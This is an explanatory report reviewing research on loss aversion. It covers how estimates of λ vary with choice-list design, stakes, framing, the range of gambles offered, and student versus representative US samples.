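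We can also ask what Brown and colleagues' regression predicts for a study like the ones Walasek and colleagues used. The baseline in the working paper is a European laboratory experiment with students, simple two-way choices and a power function with equal exponents. It has a λ of 1.99 if the researchers report the mean of individual λs. With the adjustments in the table above, that becomes about 1.72 for a median and 1.63 for an aggregate estimate. So the way researchers summarise λ could account for up to half of the gap, and at least 0.3 would remain. (This too is the writer's own estimate, and the interval around the baseline runs from 1.58 to 2.42.)

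The effect of requiring original data is harder to assess. Researchers who share their data may use different methods or find different λs from those who don't, and neither analysis shows whether this would raise or lower the average.

Refitting could explain some of the remaining difference. The λs in the larger analysis come from many models. Fitting one model to all the data removes the differences created by the choice of model, along with any bias from researchers settling on a model that gives the expected answer. But Brown and colleagues found no clear effect on λ for any of the common value functions. Measuring how much refitting contributes would require comparing the original and refitted λ for each dataset in the same 17 articles.

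Task type is the explanation with the most evidence. Many researchers use lopsided choice lists, in which most of the losses are smaller than the gain. Zeif and Yechiam give the example of a list with a fixed gain of $100 and losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100. Someone who rejects all four gambles gets a λ of 10, and the other consistent patterns of answers give 4, 2, 1.33 and 0. If people fell into these five patterns at random, their average λ would be 3.47, even though their answers would have nothing to do with loss aversion. A fitted model with a rule for noise should reduce this upward bias, because it can treat some of the inconsistency as error, so the refitting and task-design explanations may partly overlap.

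Yechiam and Zeif (2025) came closest to testing whether task design explains the differences, by reanalyzing part of the wider literature and sorting it by design. The Behavioral Scientist reports that the average λ was only about 1.07, with no reliable loss aversion, in studies where gains and losses were symmetric and came in no particular order. If that result holds up, an average like 1.955 depends heavily on how many of the studies used asymmetric or ordered lists. But researchers chose their own designs, so the two groups of studies may also differ in their stakes or participants. Separating these causes would require an experiment that varies only the design.

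## How does λ change with the stakes, the task and the people tested?

Some of the most direct experiments on how a study's design affects λ, in which researchers change only the design, grew out of a dispute about small losses. Critics had argued that loss aversion disappears when little money is at stake. Mrkva, Johnson, Gächter and Herrmann responded in *Moderating Loss Aversion* (2020). In their very large sample, the average λ was above 1 even for losses of €2 to €7, and above 2.25 in most of their studies. Zeif and Yechiam suspected that the choice lists used in those studies were inflating λ, so they repeated the tasks and then changed the lists.

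### Small changes to a choice list

The repeat gave much the same result. Of 400 people recruited online, only 23% accepted a coin toss to win or lose $6, and the average λ was 1.46. For hypothetical investments that could win $100, it was 2.38. Half the participants saw the losses in rising order, as in the original, and the other half saw them in random order. For the small coin tosses, the average λ was 1.59 in rising order and 1.32 in random order. Zeif and Yechiam think some people treat a rising list like a multiple-choice question and pick the gamble with the smallest loss as the right answer. The order made no difference in the investment task.

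Most of the losses in the lists were also smaller than the gain, so random answers look like loss aversion. Zeif and Yechiam give an example with a gain of $100 and losses from $10 to $100. Random answers would give an average score of 3.4, not the 3.47 they print, because refusing only the $100 loss gives a score of 1, not 1.33.

Few people answer at random. In the repeat, acceptance fell from about 94% for the smallest losses to 6% for the largest. But careless answers still pull a group's average towards the value that random answers would give.

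Zeif and Yechiam then ran five studies, with 2,001 people, in which the losses were evenly spaced around the gain and came in random order. In the table, the "even bet" is the coin toss with an equal gain and loss. The writer of this report calculated the last column by treating every consistent pattern of answers as equally likely, as with the 3.4 above.

| Gain | Losses | Accepted the even bet | Mean λ | Median λ | Mean λ from random answers |
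|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $4 to $8 | 50.7% | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| $6, real money | $4 to $8 | 68.5% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| $6, repeated | $4 to $8 | 52.0% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| $40 | $20 to $60 | 34.5% | 1.16 | 1.33 | 0.97 |
| $100, five losses | $25 to $175 | 27% | 1.45 | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| $100, nine losses | $25 to $175 | 33.5% | 1.64 | 1.43 | 1.25 |

Loss aversion disappeared at $6, was weak at $40 and was clearer at $100, where λ averaged 1.54 across the two studies. The result for small amounts has precedents. *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2022) cites a review in which only four of 24 studies using even bets found loss-averse choices.

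The mean λs exaggerate the effect of the stakes, though. The losses run from two-thirds to four-thirds of the gain in the $6 list, and from a quarter to one and three-quarters times the gain in the $100 lists. Wider lists allow higher scores, so people answering at random would average 0.88 in the $6 list and 1.25 or more in the $100 lists. The score of 0 for accepting everything also lowers the averages, most obviously in the real-money study, where the mean of 0.64 is below the lowest score available to anyone who refused a gamble (0.75).

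### Stakes

Measuring how many people accept even bets avoids these scoring problems. In the $40 study, the same people also considered two smaller even bets. About 64% accepted the $10 bet, 50% the $20 bet and 35% the $40 bet. In the similar study with nine losses, 34% accepted the $100 bet. Acceptance therefore fell steeply as the stakes rose to $40 and hardly changed beyond that, although the mean λ rose from 1.16 to 1.64.

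Prospect theory can produce some of this with a fixed λ if β is larger than α. But with the average exponents from Imai and colleagues, a tenfold rise in stakes would add only about 10% to the relative weight of a loss.

*On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) found that 78% of participants turned down an even bet to win or lose 100 sheqels (about $30), while only 52% turned down the same bet for 10 sheqels. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon compared stakes that differed by a factor of 200 and found little change. Some of their Rotterdam students considered gambles built around a gain of €10, and others considered gambles built around a gain of €2,000. With λ defined by the slopes at the reference point, the median was 1.24 for the small stakes and 1.35 for the large ones, a difference that could easily be chance. On even bets, 76% of the students refused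 to risk €10 and 80% refused to risk €2,000.

76% of these students refused to risk €10, but only 36% of Zeif and Yechiam's participants refused to risk $10. Stakes can't explain the difference, because the amounts were similar and the money was hypothetical in both studies. The students answered a long series of questions, and Bleichrodt and L'Haridon accept that repeated choices without feedback may have made them look more loss averse. The difference may also be due to who was tested, since the students studied economics and Zeif and Yechiam's participants were online workers.

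Rakow, Cheung and Restelli (2020), in *Losing my loss aversion*, varied the stakes by a factor of 100 by using either pence or pounds. In the first session, people accepted 55% of even bets in pence and 41% in pounds. The effect on λ was small and not statistically significant. However, Rakow and colleagues could not calculate λ for people who refused every gamble, and most of those people were in one of the groups that saw pounds, so the λs probably understate the effect.

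### The other gambles in the set

When Zeif and Yechiam put the original $6 list in random order, some people saw the even bet first. Of those, 53% accepted it, which suggests that the other gambles on the list make the even bet look worse.

Walasek and Stewart had tested a similar idea in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (2015). They started from decision by sampling, a theory that people judge an amount by its rank among the amounts they have seen recently. A $10 gain is larger than half of the gains between $0 and $20, but only a quarter of the gains between $0 and $40. If gains go up to $40 and losses only to $20, a $10 gain should therefore seem small next to a $10 loss, and people should refuse a bet with an even chance of winning or losing $10. Swapping the ranges should make them accept it. In four experiments, λ was above 1 when the gains had the wider range, close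 to 1 when the ranges matched, and sometimes below 1 when the losses had the wider range.

André and de Langhe, in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*, objected that each group's λ came from a different set of gambles. When they fitted λ only to the gambles that all groups had seen, the differences vanished. They also simulated choices from three models in which the value of an amount doesn't depend on the other amounts on offer. Loss aversion still appeared to disappear and reverse, only because the gambles differed.

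In *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021) conceded that comparing λs across different sets of gambles had been a mistake. But they pointed out that the groups accepted the shared gambles at very different rates, in the direction that decision by sampling predicts. André and de Langhe replied again in *How (Not) To Test Theory With Data*, arguing that a test of a theory should look for results that only that theory predicts.

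Rakow and colleagues' study supports the part of the finding that doesn't depend on λ. One group saw gains of 24 to 80 and losses of 12 to 40, and the other saw the ranges swapped. Both sets included three bets with equal gains and losses, of 24, 32 and 40. In the first session, people accepted these bets 30% of the time when gains had the wider range and 66% of the time when losses did. In a second session at least a day later, the figures were 29% and 53%. The median λs in the first session were 1.36 and 0.85, respectively, but André and de Langhe's objection applies to those.

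So the other gambles in a set affect whether people accept a given bet, but it is still unclear whether they change the weight people give to losses or a general reluctance to gamble. Either way, researchers can end up producing the λ they expect. Rakow and colleagues give the example of a well-known brain-imaging study by Tom and co-authors, who made the range of gains twice as wide as the range of losses because earlier work had put λ at about 2, and then found a median λ of 1.93.

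Walasek, Mullett and Stewart go further and conclude that estimating λ from risky choices is futile, which seems too pessimistic. They split a large set of choices at random, fitted λ to each half, and found that a person's rank in one half barely predicted their rank in the other. But according to Rakow and colleagues, the researchers who collected those choices found a correlation of about 0.5 between people's λs at different times. Rakow and colleagues themselves found a correlation of 0.30, even though every participant switched to a different set of gambles or a different currency unit between sessions.

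The wording of the choice also affects λ. Ert and Erev list several features of experiments that make people look more loss averse, including presenting the safe option as the status quo. Zeif and Yechiam tested this with their balanced $6 list. The average λ was 1.00 when people accepted or rejected each gamble, which makes the safe option the status quo, and 0.84 when they chose between the gamble and "get 0".

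### A representative sample of Americans

Most estimates of λ come from students, but Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, measured it in three surveys of representative US samples, with 3,000 people in all and payments that depended on their choices. The procedure adapted the questions to each person. It began with a range of possible values for λ and for curvature, updated their probabilities after every answer, and then picked the question likely to reveal the most. The starting range for λ averaged 2.3, so the method favoured loss aversion until a person's answers indicated otherwise.

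All 1,000 people in the 2020 survey also answered one fixed question, whether to take a coin toss that wins $10 or loses $12. Sixty per cent took it, compared with 28% of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Chapman and colleagues had asked 87 experts, mostly economists, to predict both figures. Their average guess was 31% for the students and 30% for the public. Only 10% of the experts said they would take the bet themselves.

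The fitted λs follow the same pattern. Between 47% and 57% of the public had a λ below 1, depending on the survey and the set of questions, compared with 16% to 32% of students. The public was more willing than students to risk losses, but more cautious when there was nothing to lose. Only 39% of the public preferred a coin toss for $15 to a certain $5.90, compared with 49% of students.

Cognitive ability, measured with nine reasoning questions, correlated more strongly with λ (0.20) than any other characteristic Chapman and colleagues examined. The link was nearly as strong after they controlled for education, income and other characteristics. People in the bottom third for ability accepted 60% of the mixed gambles that lose money on average, compared with 35% for people in the top third.

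Random answers would push acceptance towards 50%, so carelessness alone can't explain the 60%. But the bottom third accepted 74%, only 14 points more, of the gambles that make money on average, so many of them may not have weighed the amounts very closely. The fitted model also has no term for a general inclination to take or refuse gambles, so some of the loss tolerance in these surveys may be a liking for gambling.

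People's measured λs are fairly stable. Measurements taken six months apart had a correlation of 0.38, close to the 0.41 for risk aversion, and 71% of the people who were loss tolerant the first time were loss tolerant again. Loss-tolerant people were also more likely to have gambled recently and kept a larger share of their assets in stocks.

### Objections to the survey

**Starting money from the researchers.** Participants received $15 from the researchers before the main set of questions, so they may not have experienced their losses as real losses. Chapman and colleagues tested a model in which people count the $15 as part of every outcome, which turns all the losses into gains. It correctly predicted 59% of choices, compared with 74% for a model with a reference point of zero. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but the test can't detect whether people might still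 see a loss as a loss and mind it less because the money was a gift. However, the students had the same starting money and mostly refused the $10/$12 bet, so the gift doesn't explain the gap between the two groups.

Inattention doesn't seem to explain the loss tolerance. Among the roughly 90% of participants who passed all three attention checks, 53% were loss tolerant, as were 58% of the slower half of the sample. Tiredness doesn't seem to explain it either, since loss tolerance was more common when the questions came early in the survey (62%) than when they came late (53%).

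**Payment in points.** The survey company paid in points, which people could exchange only at certain totals. For example, 25,000 points bought a $15 gift card and 30,000 bought a $25 one, so someone just below a threshold might sensibly take a bad bet to reach it. Chapman and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared people with different balances or at different distances from the next threshold. The students received the cash value of their points, so the method of payment could explain why they were more cautious. But 138 members of the public who were paid in points were also under 35 and had a college education, and only 31% of them were loss tolerant, about the same as among the students.

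The adaptive questions don't explain the result either. With ordinary choice lists, 54% of the public and 35% of students were loss tolerant on one version, and 42% of the public and 23% of students were on another.

### Why earlier surveys of the public found higher values

In Brown and colleagues' regression, samples from the general population had slightly higher λs than university samples, the opposite of what Chapman and colleagues found. But the regression's estimate of the difference was too uncertain to show which group has the higher λ.

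Some of the earlier surveys could hardly have detected loss tolerance. Chapman and colleagues cite a 2011 study by von Gaudecker and colleagues, which is in Brown and colleagues' collection and reported a median λ of 2.38. It offered people 56 gambles, none of which lost money on average. If the value function is linear and the weights are equal, a person with a λ of 0.9 and a person with a λ of 0.3 would both choose every mixed gamble of this kind over nothing. Because their choices would be identical, estimates at the low end depend on the model's assumptions. Under different assumptions, the study's median ranged from 0.12 to 4.47.

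Two Dutch surveys could estimate λ for fewer than 30% of their participants, because the others sometimes chose options that were clearly worse than the alternative. If people who make such choices tend to be more loss tolerant, as the link with cognitive ability suggests, leaving them out would make the public look more loss averse than it is.

More recent surveys outside this group give mixed results. One in the UK has a preferred estimate of λ of 1.21 to 2.41 for the whole population. Another representative survey classified 43% of people as loss tolerant. The evidence that students are more loss averse than the public is therefore strongest for the United States, where Chapman and colleagues gave both groups nearly the same questions.

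### Age, sex and learning from experience

Mrkva and co-authors found that older people were more loss averse. Zeif and Yechiam found this only occasionally. Chapman and colleagues found no clear link between age and loss aversion with their longer set of questions, but with the shorter set they found that older people were less loss averse. Men had lower λs than women in Zeif and Yechiam's studies, but only when the losses were large.

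In nearly all of these studies, researchers told people the amounts and probabilities in advance. Rakow and colleagues note that loss aversion is often weaker or absent when people learn the payoffs by choosing repeatedly and seeing the results. They cite an analysis of six such tasks in which people appeared loss averse when gains were more common than losses, but much less so when the two were equally common.
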